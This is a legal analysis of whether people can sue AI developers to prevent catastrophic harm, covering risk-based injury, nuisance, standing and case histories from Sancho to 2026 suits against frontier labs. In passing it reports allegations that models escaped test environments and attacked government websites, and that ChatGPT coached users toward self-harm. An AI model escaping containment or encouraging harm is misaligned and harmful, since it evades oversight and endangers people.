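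The court accepted that a higher risk of disease from a significant exposure was an "injury" under the statute, but it refused to award damages for it. The residents' toxicologist could not say how much the risk had risen because nobody knew how the chemicals interacted, so jurors would have had to set damages for diseases that might never develop. A dissenting justice pointed out that courts already award damages for things that are hard to measure, such as a damaged reputation. The majority answered that in those cases the event has already happened.

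The court also quoted earlier cases objecting that paying for risk would give too little to the people who become ill and a windfall to everyone else. If 100 people each have a 2% chance of a disease that costs $1 million, each would receive $20,000. On average, two of them would become ill and have only $20,000 toward a $1 million loss, while the other 98 would keep money for a disease they never had. This is a good objection to damages, but it doesn't apply to a plaintiff who only wants an injunction to remove the danger, because an injunction awards no money.

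The resident with a 2% estimate of a national catastrophe could quantify her risk, unlike the New Jersey plaintiffs, but 2% may be too low for her to recover damages. The New Jersey court left open whether people could recover if experts showed that the disease was reasonably probable, and many courts take "reasonably probable" to mean more likely than not.

The Supreme Court of California adopted that threshold for fear of cancer in *Potter v. Firestone Tire & Rubber Co* (1993). Firestone, which made tyres near Salinas, sent liquid industrial waste to a landfill after promising the operators that it would not. In 1977 the plant's engineer explained in a memo how to dispose of the waste properly. A production manager, sent to make the plant more profitable, decided that this cost too much and went back to using the landfill. In 1984 four people living near the landfill discovered benzene,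 vinyl chloride and other chemicals in their wells.

None of the neighbours who sued Firestone had cancer. The trial judge awarded them $800,000 for their fear of developing it, $142,975 for medical monitoring and $2.6 million in punitive damages, among other sums. The Supreme Court of California held that someone without a physical injury can normally recover for fear of cancer only if, according to reliable medical opinion, she is more likely than not to develop it. Justice Ronald George, in a separate opinion that Cetient reproduces, would have allowed the neighbours to recover even if Firestone had been only negligent.

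The resident's chance of dying in the catastrophe was about 1 in 1,650, so it would have to be more than 800 times higher to meet the California rule. But the court made an exception for "oppression, fraud, or malice", where a serious, genuine and reasonable fear is enough. That exception might cover a developer that hid a test result. The trial judge relied on the 1977 memorandum to find that Firestone's conduct was outrageous, and the resident would need something similar from the developer's files before she could convincingly allege that the exception applies. The former employee who told her about the test might be able to supply it.

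*Metro-North v. Buckley* (1997, reproduced on FindLaw) is less favorable to plaintiffs. Michael Buckley repaired pipes under Grand Central Terminal and, from 1985 to 1988, spent about an hour each working day tearing off asbestos insulation. He and his colleagues got so dusty that people called them "the snowmen of Grand Central". His experts estimated that the exposure had raised his risk of dying from an asbestos-related disease by 1 to 5 percentage points. The railroad admitted that it had been negligent and had known of the hazard by 1986.

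Buckley lost in the Supreme Court, where seven justices held that he could not recover damages for emotional distress under the federal statute on railroad workers' injuries until he had symptoms. Justice Stephen Breyer's majority opinion cited an estimate that 21 million Americans had been exposed to asbestos at work, and asked how a jury could tell a genuine fear from an exaggerated one. He also worried that early payments for fear would leave less money for people who later became ill. Justices Ruth Bader Ginsburg and John Paul Stevens agreed that the distress claim failed, but only because Buckley had not produced objective evidence of severe distress.

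Buckley's added risk was 16 to 80 times the resident's and at least 2,000 times the 1 in 200,000 risk that gave the NRDC standing in the pesticide case. Being at risk can therefore be enough to give someone standing in federal court but not enough for a tort claim.

A worker who already has a related disease has a much stronger claim. In a 2003 case involving a different Ayers, the U.S. Supreme Court let railroad workers with asbestosis, a lung disease, recover damages for their fear of cancer. *Buckley* interpreted a federal statute and does not bind state courts on their own law. However, a U.S. Department of Justice brief cites Texas, Georgia and Alabama rulings that relied on it to reject claims by people without symptoms.

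Breyer distinguished Buckley from people who had nearly been in an accident. Under the "zone of danger" test, a person in immediate danger of physical harm can recover damages for the fright. In one case he cited, a train narrowly missed the plaintiff. If someone used the developer's model to release chlorine gas at the water utility and an operator closed the valve in time, an employee standing beside the tank might have a claim, but the resident several miles away probably would not.

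### Medical monitoring

Medical monitoring claims, which seek the cost of regular examinations to catch a disease early, are the main exception to the rule against suing before symptoms appear. The New Jersey court explained the reasoning with a hypothetical from a federal ruling, in which a motorcyclist runs a red light and knocks down a pedestrian. Doctors test the pedestrian for head injuries and find none, but the motorcyclist should still pay for the tests because the pedestrian would not otherwise have had that bill.

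The court allowed monitoring costs if expert evidence showed the examinations were reasonable and necessary, given the extent of the exposure, the toxicity of the chemicals, the seriousness of the diseases, the increase in risk, and the value of early diagnosis. Plaintiffs did not have to show that the risk exceeded 50%, or put a number on it at all. The judges added that early claims make polluters pay while the link between the pollution and the exposure is still easy to prove. This also suggests that such suits can bring out records long before anyone becomes ill.

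Buckley asked for $950 a year for 36 years of medical monitoring, or about $34,200. The Supreme Court refused to recognise a right to a lump sum, noting that courts that allowed monitoring had tended to prefer supervised funds. It left open whether a more limited remedy might be available. Justice Ginsburg would have let him proceed under a federal appeals court's four-part test. The test required significant exposure to a proven hazard through negligence, a significantly increased risk of a serious latent disease, a doctor's recommendation of extra testing because of the exposure, and tests that make early treatment possible and useful.

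States disagree on whether people who are not yet ill can sue for the cost of medical monitoring. The highest courts of New Jersey, California, Utah, Pennsylvania, West Virginia, Missouri, Massachusetts and Maryland have allowed some version of the claim, though New Jersey's later refused to extend it to product liability suits. Vermont's legislature created such a claim in 2022. The highest courts of Alabama, Kentucky, Michigan, Mississippi and New York have rejected it.

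Two suits by smokers show how much the state can matter. In both, people over 50 who had smoked Marlboro cigarettes heavily but did not have lung cancer asked Philip Morris to pay for scans that could detect it early. A Massachusetts court allowed the claim in 2009, relying on evidence that smoking had already caused small changes in the plaintiffs' lung tissue. A jury eventually found for the company. A New York court refused to recognise the claim in 2013.

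Later rulings have mostly gone against plaintiffs. In 2020 the Supreme Court of Illinois rejected a suit by Chicago residents who said that work on the city's water pipes had exposed them to lead. In 2023 the highest courts of New Hampshire and Delaware rejected claims over industrial chemicals, holding that a higher risk of illness is not by itself an injury.

Even where a state allows monitoring, the plaintiff has to connect her exposure to the defendant. Kevin Hardwick, an Ohio firefighter, sued chemical manufacturers over PFAS, long-lasting chemicals found in the blood of almost everyone in the country. He asked for a panel of scientists to study their effects. This is close to what the resident wants, because the main benefit of his suit would have been information. A trial judge let him represent about 11.8 million people in Ohio, but in 2023 a federal appeals court ordered the case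 dismissed for lack of standing because he had not traced the chemicals in his blood to any particular company.

A monitoring claim could fit some AI hazards. If a chatbot gave thousands of users dangerous advice about their medication, those who followed it might need tests even if they felt well, and the company's logs might show who they were. The resident has no latent disease, and no doctor would prescribe a test for the danger of a cyberattack on her water utility. She could argue that security inspections at the utility are like medical check-ups, but the utility would pay for them, so it would be a better plaintiff. It would still have to persuade a court to extend a doctrine about illness to the cost of protecting equipment.

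### Products that have not failed

Plaintiffs have also sued over dangerous products that have not yet hurt them. In *Against Liability for Private Risk-Exposure*, Scheuerman wrote more than a decade ago that courts were "intractably divided" over these suits, which led plaintiffs to look for states where they were more likely to win. She argues that risk alone is not a harm and that, even if it were, neither economic efficiency nor justice would support making companies pay for it.

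One of the cases she cites concerned Firestone tyres, which the company recalled in 2000 after some came apart on the road. Owners whose tyres had not failed sued, arguing that their tyres and cars were worth less than they had paid. In 2002 the federal appeals court in Chicago refused to let them sue as a nationwide class. Judge Frank Easterbrook wrote that "no injury, no tort" was part of every state's law. The owners relied instead on warranty and consumer fraud claims, and he thought state laws on these differed too much for one trial.

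These theories treat the danger as a financial loss, which the buyer has already suffered by paying too much. Some courts reject this argument if the product has worked properly. In 1999 another federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of a suit over General Motors' anti-lock brakes because the plaintiffs' own brakes had never malfunctioned. California courts can be more generous. In 2001 an appeals court there let homeowners sue over concrete foundations that had not yet cracked, if they could prove that the defect was substantially certain to make the foundations fail during their useful life.

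A business that paid for an AI model could therefore claim that it overpaid because the developer concealed a serious flaw. Courts in a strict state might require it to show that the flaw had affected its own use of the model. Courts in a more lenient state might require proof that a failure was nearly certain, and a 2% chance would not be enough. The resident could not make this claim because she bought nothing from the developer.

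### Public and anticipatory nuisance

A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with a right that the public shares, such as the use of a road or access to clean water. Unlike negligence, it lets a court order a defendant to remove a danger before anyone is hurt. When the New Jersey court upheld the award for examinations, it drew on the well-known case of Reserve Mining, an iron ore processor. The company was releasing waste into Lake Superior and the air of Silver Bay, Minnesota, and people feared that fibres in the waste caused cancer. In 1975 a federal appeals court could not find that harm was more likely than not, but it ordered the company to remove the hazard on reasonable terms because there was "a reasonable medical concern for the public health".

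This standard of proof is much lower than California's for fear of cancer, and the resident's evidence might meet it. But Reserve Mining was already discharging the waste, and the governments suing it relied on pollution statutes as well as nuisance law. The court also gave the company time to change its process instead of closing the plant immediately.

To sue, a private person generally also has to show that she has suffered a harm different in kind from everyone else's, and the resident shares her danger with the whole town. A state attorney general or a city can usually sue without showing this, so her best option may be to take what she knows to an official, who could sue and demand the report in discovery.

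Officials would then have to persuade the court that nuisance law applies to AI models. Rhode Island's highest court rejected a nuisance suit over lead paint in 2008, partly because the manufacturers no longer controlled the paint when it was poisoning children. Oklahoma's highest court overturned a $465 million judgment against Johnson & Johnson over opioids in 2021, and Ohio's highest court ruled in 2024 that a state statute barred nuisance claims over the sale of opioids. A developer that runs a model on its own servers has more control over it than a paint company has over paint already on a wall, since the developer can change the safeguards or shut off access. If the developer has published the model's weights (the numbers that make the model work) so that anyone can run it, its position is closer to the paint company's.

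Anticipatory nuisance allows a court to stop an activity that has not begun, but judges have been cautious about using it. According to a National Academies book chapter, American courts traditionally thought that an order against a distant wrong would be speculative and prone to error. Courts usually require proof that the harm is highly probable or reasonably certain, and they often refuse to issue an order if the defendant could carry on the activity safely. They sometimes do act, though. The Illinois Supreme Court upheld an order to close a hazardous waste landfill at Wilsonville because of the harm it was likely to cause.

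In 1966 the Connecticut Supreme Court reversed a trial judge's injunction that barred a charity from opening a house for parolees. The neighbours who sued feared that the parolees would commit crimes and that their own homes would lose value, but the court found these fears too speculative. The resident's case has the same weakness. Evidence that a particular group was trying to obtain the model for an attack would help her more than a higher general estimate of the risk.

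At the start of the case, however, she would only have to plausibly allege that the harm was probable enough. Federal Rule 11, which many states copy, lets a lawyer allege facts that discovery will probably support, as long as the lawyer identifies them as such in the complaint. A plaintiff who seeks a preliminary injunction can also ask the judge for early discovery. If the former employee remembered that the report described an attack as likely, the resident could allege this and ask for the report to prove it. But if he remembered a figure of 2%, she could not honestly allege that the harm was highly probable.

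## Case histories of suits to prevent a catastrophe

A few people have sued to stop something they thought might ruin a state or destroy the planet. Judges dismissed their cases within months, before any discovery. Other plaintiffs have sued over a danger that had not yet materialised and received a full hearing, in one case a trial lasting 104 days. Comparing the two groups gives a better idea of what the resident would need than the doctrine alone.

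### The Large Hadron Collider

In March 2008, Luis Sancho and Walter Wagner asked the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii to stop the Large Hadron Collider, which was nearly ready to start. According to the court's *Sancho v. U.S. Department of Energy et al* (2008), they feared that its particle collisions could destroy the Earth. The collisions might turn the planet into a "strangelet", a lump of exotic matter. They might also create a tiny black hole into which the Earth would fall, or a particle called a magnetic monopole that would set off a runaway reaction. Sancho and Wagner acknowledged that other scientists had competing theories.

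They sued the US Department of Energy, the National Science Foundation, the American laboratory Fermilab, and CERN, the European organisation that was building the collider. They relied mainly on the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which requires a federal agency to study the environmental effects of a major project before going ahead with it. They also cited two European policy documents on precaution, but Chief Judge Helen Gillmor rejected that argument because neither was part of US law.

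Gillmor dismissed the case on 26 September 2008, about two weeks after CERN had sent the first beams around the ring, without deciding whether the collider was dangerous. She concluded that it was not a federal project, so NEPA did not apply and she had no jurisdiction. The United States had contributed $531 million of an estimated $5.84 billion, or about 9%, and earlier courts had found 10% too little to make a project federal. It had also agreed to help build 38 of roughly 1,890 superconducting magnets, and it had a non-voting seat on CERN's council. The government had argued that the plaintiffs lacked standing as well, but she did not need to decide that.

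Wagner appealed, and in *Luis Sancho, et al v. US Department of Energy, et al* (2010) three Ninth Circuit judges upheld the dismissal on different grounds. They held that he lacked standing because he had alleged, at most, that the experiments had "potential adverse consequences". He would have lost even if his fear had counted as an injury. The judges wrote that "destruction of the earth" was in no way attributable to the US government's failure to write an environmental study. An order from an American court also would not have stopped the experiments, because CERN owned and ran the collider and Wagner had never properly served it with the complaint.

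The case is a limited guide to disputes over hidden evidence, because CERN's safety group had already reviewed the collisions and found no basis for concern, and the government attached the review to its court papers. Sancho and Wagner were disputing a published assessment that most physicists accepted, whereas the resident wants to read one that nobody outside the company has seen. But at the start of a case, a plaintiff who needs discovery to show a credible threat looks much the same to a judge as one who has no evidence.

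### Cousart and Hunt

In May 2024, Judge Vince Chhabria in San Francisco dismissed the complaint in *Cousart v. OpenAI*. The plaintiffs objected to OpenAI's collection of personal data to train its models, and also wrote at length about AI's risks to humanity. *Hunt v. OpenAI, Inc* (2025), from the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii, quotes his ruling. Chhabria accepted that AI might raise grave concerns for society, but he reminded the plaintiffs that they were "in a court of law, not a town hall meeting". He thought the complaint included policy grievances that federal courts could not resolve.

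Defendants use warnings of catastrophe to their advantage. According to PC Gamer's *Microsoft says AI data privacy lawsuit 'devotes 198 pages to doomsday hyperbole'*, Microsoft objected that the plaintiffs had not said what private information it took from them or how it had harmed any of them individually. Someone with an ordinary privacy claim may be better off leaving out such warnings.

Tamlyn Hunt had no ordinary claim to fall back on. Hunt, a lawyer in Hawaii who had worked on AI policy for several years, sued OpenAI in federal court on 6 May 2025. He wanted an injunction to keep the company's products out of Hawaii until it could demonstrate comprehensive safety measures. He made five claims under state law:

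1. Public nuisance.
2. Breach of the public trust doctrine, under which Hawaii must protect its natural resources.
3. Product liability for a defective design.
4. Product liability for failure to warn.
5. Negligent design.

Judge Jill Otake granted OpenAI's motion to dismiss on 17 September 2025 because Hunt lacked standing. She quoted eight of his predictions, which relied on words like "could", "may" and "potential" and concerned lost jobs, disruption to tourism, misuse of Hawaiian culture, misinformation and similar harms. She found them too speculative under *Clapper*, the Supreme Court's surveillance case, and too general. Hunt also had not explained how they would affect him differently from other people in Hawaii.

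Otake's ruling does not settle how a court would treat a plaintiff who alleged a calculable chance of her own death. Hunt's complaint repeated warnings about extreme risks from AI, but the specific harms he listed were mostly economic and cultural, and he did not tie them to his own job or home.

Hunt argued that his expertise and his years of advocacy gave him a personal stake, and cited decisions by Hawaii's highest court. Otake replied that federal courts apply a stricter test. One precedent she cited was *Johnson v. Weinberger* (1988), another preventive suit, in which Clifford Johnson, who worked with computers at Stanford, challenged the government's ability to launch nuclear missiles in response to a computerised warning of attack. The Ninth Circuit held that his "computer expertise" did not give him standing.

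Filing in federal court may therefore have hurt Hunt's case. If he had filed in state court, OpenAI could not have ended the case by moving it to federal court and then disputing his standing.

Otake also held that the injunction would not solve the problem, since other companies could keep offering similar systems in Hawaii. Hunt pointed to OpenAI's dominant market position and to *Massachusetts v. EPA*, where the Supreme Court accepted a remedy that would only slow climate change. Otake distinguished that case because Congress had given people a procedural right to challenge the agency's decision, and Hunt had no such right. Her reasoning weakens the resident's argument that a modest reduction in her risk should be enough, although other district judges are free to disagree.

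Otake rejected the public trust claim permanently because the doctrine imposes duties on the state and not on private companies. She gave Hunt until 8 October to rewrite the other four claims. He filed an amended complaint and asked for an injunction again. *Judge Wants OpenAI's Response To Motion For Restraining Order* (Mealey's, 2025) reports that she ordered OpenAI to respond on 9 October. According to *OpenAI Says Hawaii Man's Complaints About AI Not Grounds For Injunction* (Mealey's, 2025), the company answered that possible future harms were not an injury and that barring it from Hawaii would not remedy them. It is unclear from public reports how she ruled after that.

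OpenAI had also argued that regulating AI is a political question for Congress and the president. In Scientific American's *Why I'm Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT*, Hunt wrote that he was not comfortable leaving regulation to them, since they had done nothing. Otake did not rule on this defence. If a judge accepted it, even a plaintiff with an injury sufficient to sue would lose.

### Wilsonville's landfill

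The village of Wilsonville, Illinois, had a much better case. In 1976, with the approval of the state's environmental agency, the company SCA Services opened a landfill for hazardous chemicals partly inside the village limits. The site lay above an abandoned coal mine. The village sued in 1977, claiming that the landfill was a public nuisance.

Experts for the village predicted that the old mine would subside and crack the ground beneath the waste, letting chemicals escape toward the groundwater. One also predicted that incompatible chemicals would react and cause explosions, fires or poisonous gas. SCA's experts disagreed, and one called the landfill among the most advanced in the country. After 104 days of trial, the judge ordered SCA to close the site and dig up and remove the waste. In *Village of Wilsonville v. SCA Services* (1981), the Supreme Court of Illinois upheld the whole order,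 finding it highly probable that the landfill would cause a substantial injury.

This case is the best counterexample to the argument that a private company need not answer for a danger until someone is hurt. SCA had a permit and nobody had been poisoned, yet it had to defend its site in detail, with witnesses the village could cross-examine. But the villagers were already putting up with dust, smells and spills from trucks, so some of the harm had already begun. The village also knew roughly what SCA had buried and could hire geologists to study the ground. The resident's water utility could not examine a developer's unreleased model in the same way.

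Justice Howard Ryan agreed with the result but thought the majority's standard was too strict. He argued that a court should require less certainty when the potential harm is more severe, and that some harms are so devastating that a court should act even if they are uncertain. This is close to the expected-value test that would favour the resident, but Ryan wrote only for himself and the majority did not adopt his rule.

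### Engineered bacteria

NEPA, which did not help Sancho and Wagner, stopped an experiment in California. Scientists at the University of California had altered a common bacterium that helps frost form on plants. They planned to spray the new version on a plot of potatoes to see whether it would protect the plants from frost. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which oversaw federally funded genetic engineering, approved the test in 1983. It would have been one of the first deliberate releases of an engineered organism into the open air.

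The Foundation on Economic Trends, a group led by the activist Jeremy Rifkin, and other plaintiffs sued the NIH, and in 1984 Judge John Sirica blocked the field experiment with bacteria that the agency had approved. The D.C. Circuit upheld that part of his order in *Foundation on Economic Trends v. Heckler* (1985) because the NIH had not properly considered whether the bacteria might spread beyond the field. The NIH had to do a better assessment before the experiment could go ahead. The court lifted Sirica's broader ban on approving other experiments of the kind.

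Rifkin's group only had to show that the agency had skipped a step that Congress required, not that the bacteria would probably cause a disaster. The scientists sprayed their potatoes in 1987, after further review, and no disaster followed. One could say that the suit delayed a harmless experiment by about three years, or that it worked as the statute intended, because the government had to examine the danger before the release and put its reasoning in writing.

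An AI developer seems unlikely to face the same suit. NEPA applies to federal agencies, so it does not cover a private company that needs neither federal money nor a federal permit to train a model. Courts have also become less receptive to NEPA suits. In 1991 the D.C. Circuit rejected another of the foundation's suits and doubted that a group could sue merely because a missing study deprived it of information. In 2025 the Supreme Court told judges to defer heavily to agencies in NEPA cases.

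A suit of this kind also doesn't usually lead to discovery. A judge normally reviews the record that the agency compiled, so the plaintiff sees the agency's reasons and the documents it considered. If Congress required AI models to get an agency's approval, a successful challenge to an approval might produce a public safety assessment without revealing the developer's own files.

### Nuclear reactors and warm lakes

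*Duke Power v. Carolina Environmental Study Group* (1978) shows how plaintiffs can use a smaller harm to get a court to consider a possible catastrophe. The federal Price-Anderson Act capped total liability for a nuclear accident at $560 million. An environmental group, a labour union and 40 people living near two planned power plants in the Carolinas argued that the cap was unconstitutional because victims of a large accident might not be fully compensated.

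The Supreme Court found that the neighbours had standing even though the plants were still under construction and no accident had happened. The reactors would warm two lakes that the neighbours used for recreation and would release small amounts of radiation during normal operation. After a hearing, the trial judge found that Duke Power would not have built the plants without the cap, so a ruling against the cap would probably have prevented these effects. Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote that the Court did not need to decide whether the possibility of an accident would have been enough for standing.

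The neighbours still lost, because the Court upheld the cap. But it ruled that their injury did not have to match their legal argument, so they could sue because of warm water and then argue about a meltdown.

An equivalent plaintiff today might live beside a data centre where a developer trains its models and suffer from the noise or exhaust of its gas turbines. Her injury would not be speculative, but the developer would still have to be breaking a law, and an order enforcing that law would have to relieve the noise or exhaust. If she sued over the exhaust, she could demand emissions data in discovery, but she would probably never see a test of whether the model can attack a water utility.

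### One ChatGPT user

The fastest success came in April 2026 in a California state court. A woman suing under the name Jane Doe wanted OpenAI to cut off her former boyfriend's access to ChatGPT. Edelson PC's *Plaintiff Jane Doe's Ex Parte Application* (2026), filed by her lawyers, alleges that he used ChatGPT to write dozens of fake psychological reports about her and sent them to her family, friends and clients. It also alleges that he left her threatening voicemails and texted her, "Who is going to kill you?"

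In August 2025, OpenAI had deactivated his account after its safety systems flagged the account for "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity. OpenAI rejected his appeal, then reversed its decision the next day and apologised to him. Doe reported him to OpenAI that November. The company called her report "extremely serious and troubling", and she says she heard nothing more. Police arrested him in January 2026 over bomb threats and assault with a deadly weapon. On 8 April a court ordered his release because of a procedural failure by the state, and Doe sued the next day.

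She knew about the weapons flag because the man happened to blind-copy her on his emails to OpenAI. Otherwise, she would have had trouble alleging that the company knew he was dangerous, which was central to her negligence claim. In the resident's case, the former employee would provide the evidence of what the company knew, but he would be taking a legal risk by talking.

Doe's lawyers asked the court to order OpenAI to keep him off its products, warn potential victims, and hand over his complete chat logs. They also asked for early discovery of the company's internal messages about the flag and his reinstatement. They argued that California law let her seek an injunction before a threatened harm occurred, and that the more harm she faced while waiting, the less proof of her legal claim a judge should require.

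Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026) reports that on 13 April Judge Harold Kahn ordered OpenAI to keep the account locked until a hearing on 6 May and to give Doe's lawyers the chat logs by 17 April. OpenAI said it had already suspended the account on 8 April. Doe's lawyers were therefore due to receive records within eight days of filing the complaint, long before discovery would begin in an ordinary lawsuit.

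The law professor Eugene Volokh criticizes the order in *Court Orders OpenAI to Cut off (for 3 Weeks) ChatGPT Access* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026). He objects that the man was not a party to the case and could not defend his right to free speech, and he asks whether a court could likewise order Google to close someone's Gmail account. OpenAI raised a similar point at the hearing, citing a 2017 Supreme Court decision that struck down a law barring sex offenders from social media.

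Although the order aims to prevent future harm, Doe had already suffered months of harassment. Her past injuries gave her a negligence claim, and the threats made it urgent. The case therefore shows that a court can open an AI company's files quickly to stop a harm from getting worse, but not that a court would do so before the first harm.

### What the successful plaintiffs had

The cases differ on four points that seem to have mattered.

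| Case | Was a plaintiff closer to the danger than the public? | Did a statute require a procedure? | Was there evidence of how likely the harm was? | Could the court bind whoever controlled the danger? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Sancho* | No | Yes, but not for this project | A published review found no danger | No | Dismissed after six months |
| *Cousart* | Not as to the risks to humanity | No | Not considered | Only in part | Complaint dismissed |
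| *Hunt* | No | No | General warnings | Only in part | Dismissed after four months |
| *Wilsonville* | Yes | Not needed | Yes, from experts on both sides | Yes | Landfill closed |
| *Heckler* | Not clearly | Yes | Not needed | Yes | Experiment delayed |
| *Duke Power* | Yes | No | Not needed for the accident | Yes | Standing found, but the cap upheld |
| Jane Doe | Yes | No | Yes, threats and a police record | Yes | Account locked and logs ordered |

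Only the last point, whether an order against the defendant could stop the danger, separates all the suits that went forward from all those that did not. In *Heckler*, the NIH could withhold its approval, and in Wilsonville the company could close its own site. The Hawaii court had no power over CERN, and an order against OpenAI would have left its competitors' products on sale. AI plaintiffs will face this problem whenever several companies build similar systems, as they do now. The resident could best respond by focusing on something that only one developer can do, such as fixing a flaw in its own model that makes attacks easier.

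Living near the hazard and having a procedural statute to sue under seem to substitute for one another. Wilsonville's residents needed no special statute because they lived next to the waste. Rifkin's group had no obvious connection to the potato field but could rely on NEPA. Hunt had neither. Most people worried about AI catastrophe are in his position, since no federal law gives the public a say before a company trains a model.

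Expert evidence about the likelihood of harm decided Wilsonville, where the trial judge had to weigh contradictory forecasts. It played little part in the dismissals, because the judges ended those cases before reaching the question. Better experts might have helped Hunt describe a more specific danger, but they would not have given him a remedy that reached other companies. *Duke Power* suggests that a plaintiff with a small but certain injury can more easily rely on that injury and avoid the question of probability altogether.

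These seven cases are not a random sample. Suits to prevent a catastrophe get attention when they are eccentric or successful, so unremarkable failures are probably missing. *Heckler* and *Duke Power* also predate *Lujan*, the 1992 decision that tightened the rules on who can sue in federal court, and a similar plaintiff might fail today.

### Would a lawyer have helped?

Sancho, Wagner and Hunt represented themselves, and some of their mistakes reflect this. Sancho and Wagner's complaint about the collider did not say why the court had jurisdiction, and Gillmor remarked that they seemed to think they had invoked federal jurisdiction simply by suing in a federal court. They filed their main response a week late. They orally disputed the government's evidence about who controlled the collider, but submitted no substantive written evidence of their own. Hunt requested emergency relief in his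 amended complaint but did not file the separate motion that the rules require, and he based a claim against a private company on a doctrine about the state's duties. Otake did not read his complaint as generously as she would have read a layman's, because Hunt is a lawyer.

A good lawyer would have avoided these mistakes and probably still lost both cases. No lawyer could have raised the American share of the collider's cost much above 9% or given a judge in Honolulu power over CERN. A lawyer might have told Hunt to start in state court, or to find a plaintiff whose livelihood a particular OpenAI product was about to destroy, but that plaintiff's case would have been more about jobs than catastrophe. The *Cousart* plaintiffs had professional lawyers, and their complaint still failed.

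The lack of a lawyer may be partly due to how American plaintiffs' lawyers are paid. They often work for a share of the damages, and an injunction against a future disaster produces none. Doe's lawyers had an injured client who could also seek money. Someone whose only complaint is that she might die in a catastrophe may have to represent herself or rely on a charity or a public official.

### Suing over existential risk in 2026

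In the autumn of 2026, as AI executives warned more openly about their own products, lawyers considered whether anyone could act on the warnings by suing. The headline of *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* (Kang, 2026), an article for the legal news service Law360, gives their answer as "Not So Fast". Two months later Matthew Platkin, a former attorney general of New Jersey, brought such a suit.

On 12 November, Platkin sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco Superior Court on behalf of four nonprofits, including the consumer group Public Citizen. Common Dreams' *Landmark Lawsuit Aims to Stop Big Tech's Advanced, Unregulated, and 'Insane' AI* quotes him calling it "patently illegal" to develop and release products that a company knows are unsafe. He wants the court to act before the harm becomes irreversible. The nonprofits seek an injunction against developing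 and deploying the most advanced models. Legal Reader's *Internet Safety Groups, Consumer Advocates Sue AI Industry Over New Risks* reports that the injunction would also bar work on AI that continuously improves itself without human oversight.

This suit avoids several of Hunt's problems. It names five leading developers, so they cannot easily argue that an order would leave their main American rivals free to continue, although they can still point to companies abroad. It is in state court, where the federal rules on standing do not apply. According to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*, the complaint describes future risks and past incidents, including some in which models escaped their test environments and attacked government websites.

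It also uses the executives' own statements. Scripps News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze models, warning of 'catastrophic' risks* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at one in four. A plaintiff can quote this without discovery, and a company would struggle to dismiss its own chief executive's estimate. But Amodei was talking about AI in general, so a judge could accept the figure and still ask what a particular company's current model is likely to do. The public statements don't show that, but the company's internal tests might.

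The nonprofits are suing under California's Unfair Competition Law. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) reports that they apply the law to developing superintelligence and to AI that improves itself, among other practices. To sue under this law, a private plaintiff must have lost money or property because of the practice. The nonprofits say they had to divert resources from other planned work.

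That argument would probably fail in federal court, as the medical associations' argument did in the 2024 abortion drug case. But in 2023 California's highest court let a medical association sue the insurer Aetna under the Unfair Competition Law after the association's staff had spent time responding to an Aetna policy that threatened its mission. The nonprofits will presumably rely on that decision, and the companies will say that these groups campaign against AI anyway.

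The day after the filing, Bot Mutiny reported that no defendant had responded and no court had ruled. Even if the nonprofits have standing, the breadth of their request may count against them. Kahn locked one account at almost no cost to OpenAI, but freezing development at five companies would affect hundreds of billions of dollars of investment. A judge could easily decide that Congress should make that choice.

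State governments are also suing, and they do not have to show the special injury that private plaintiffs must show in a nuisance case. According to the Hindustan Times, Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026 for misrepresenting ChatGPT's safety and harming children. In September the state asked the judge to bar the company from developing new models without outside oversight, and that motion was still pending in November. Eight more states sued OpenAI in October, alleging that ChatGPT had coached users to harm themselves or others. They want financial penalties and an order barring the company from building self-improving models unless it can ensure that the models are aligned with human values.

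The states are suing over harms that have already happened and asking for orders that would also prevent much larger ones, which is roughly the approach that worked in *Duke Power*. If judges don't dismiss their complaints, the states will be able to demand records about how ChatGPT treated teenagers. OpenAI could fairly object that its tests of an unreleased model have little to do with the teenagers' injuries. Whether the states see those tests may depend on how closely a judge thinks they relate to the injuries.

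## Statistical studies of cases dismissed before discovery

Even a plaintiff with standing and a claim that the law recognises can lose before discovery, because a federal judge will dismiss her complaint if it contains too few facts. The Supreme Court tightened this requirement in 2007 and 2009. Researchers have since tried to count how many plaintiffs it stops, but disagree about the number and whether anyone can measure it.

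### The plausibility standard

Federal Rule 8(a) requires a complaint to contain "a short and plain statement of the claim". In *Conley v. Gibson* (1957), the Supreme Court held that a judge should dismiss a complaint only if it appeared "beyond doubt" that the plaintiff could prove no set of facts entitling him to relief. For the next fifty years, a plaintiff could describe his grievance in general terms and use discovery to find the details.

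*Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) raised the standard a complaint must meet to reach discovery. Telephone subscribers accused the regional phone companies of agreeing not to compete in one another's territories. They had no direct evidence of an agreement, but pointed out that none of the companies had entered another's market. Justice David Souter wrote that this behaviour was equally consistent with a conspiracy and with each company deciding for itself that expansion would be unprofitable. The subscribers needed facts "plausibly suggesting (not merely consistent with)" an agreement.

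*Ashcroft v. Iqbal* (2009) extended the rule to all civil suits. Javaid Iqbal, a Pakistani Muslim, was among those the government held in a maximum security unit after the September 11 attacks. He alleged that guards had beaten him, and that Attorney General John Ashcroft and FBI director Robert Mueller had adopted the detention policy because of the prisoners' race, religion or national origin. The Court found his complaint insufficient by five votes to four.

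Under Justice Anthony Kennedy's opinion, judges first set aside statements that merely assert the defendant's liability. They then use "judicial experience and common sense" to decide whether the remaining facts make liability plausible, which Kennedy said means more than possible but not necessarily probable. He thought the detentions had an obvious innocent explanation, because the hijackers were Arab Muslims and a lawful investigation would naturally fall mostly on Arab Muslims. The economist Gelbach (2012), in *Locking the Doors to Discovery*, objects that what one person considers common sense may seem closed-minded to another.

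### When the facts are in the defendant's files

Critics of the two rulings call the result a Catch-22. A plaintiff may need discovery to learn the facts that make her complaint plausible, but she cannot get discovery until her complaint is plausible. The problem is worst when the claim depends on what the defendant knew or intended.

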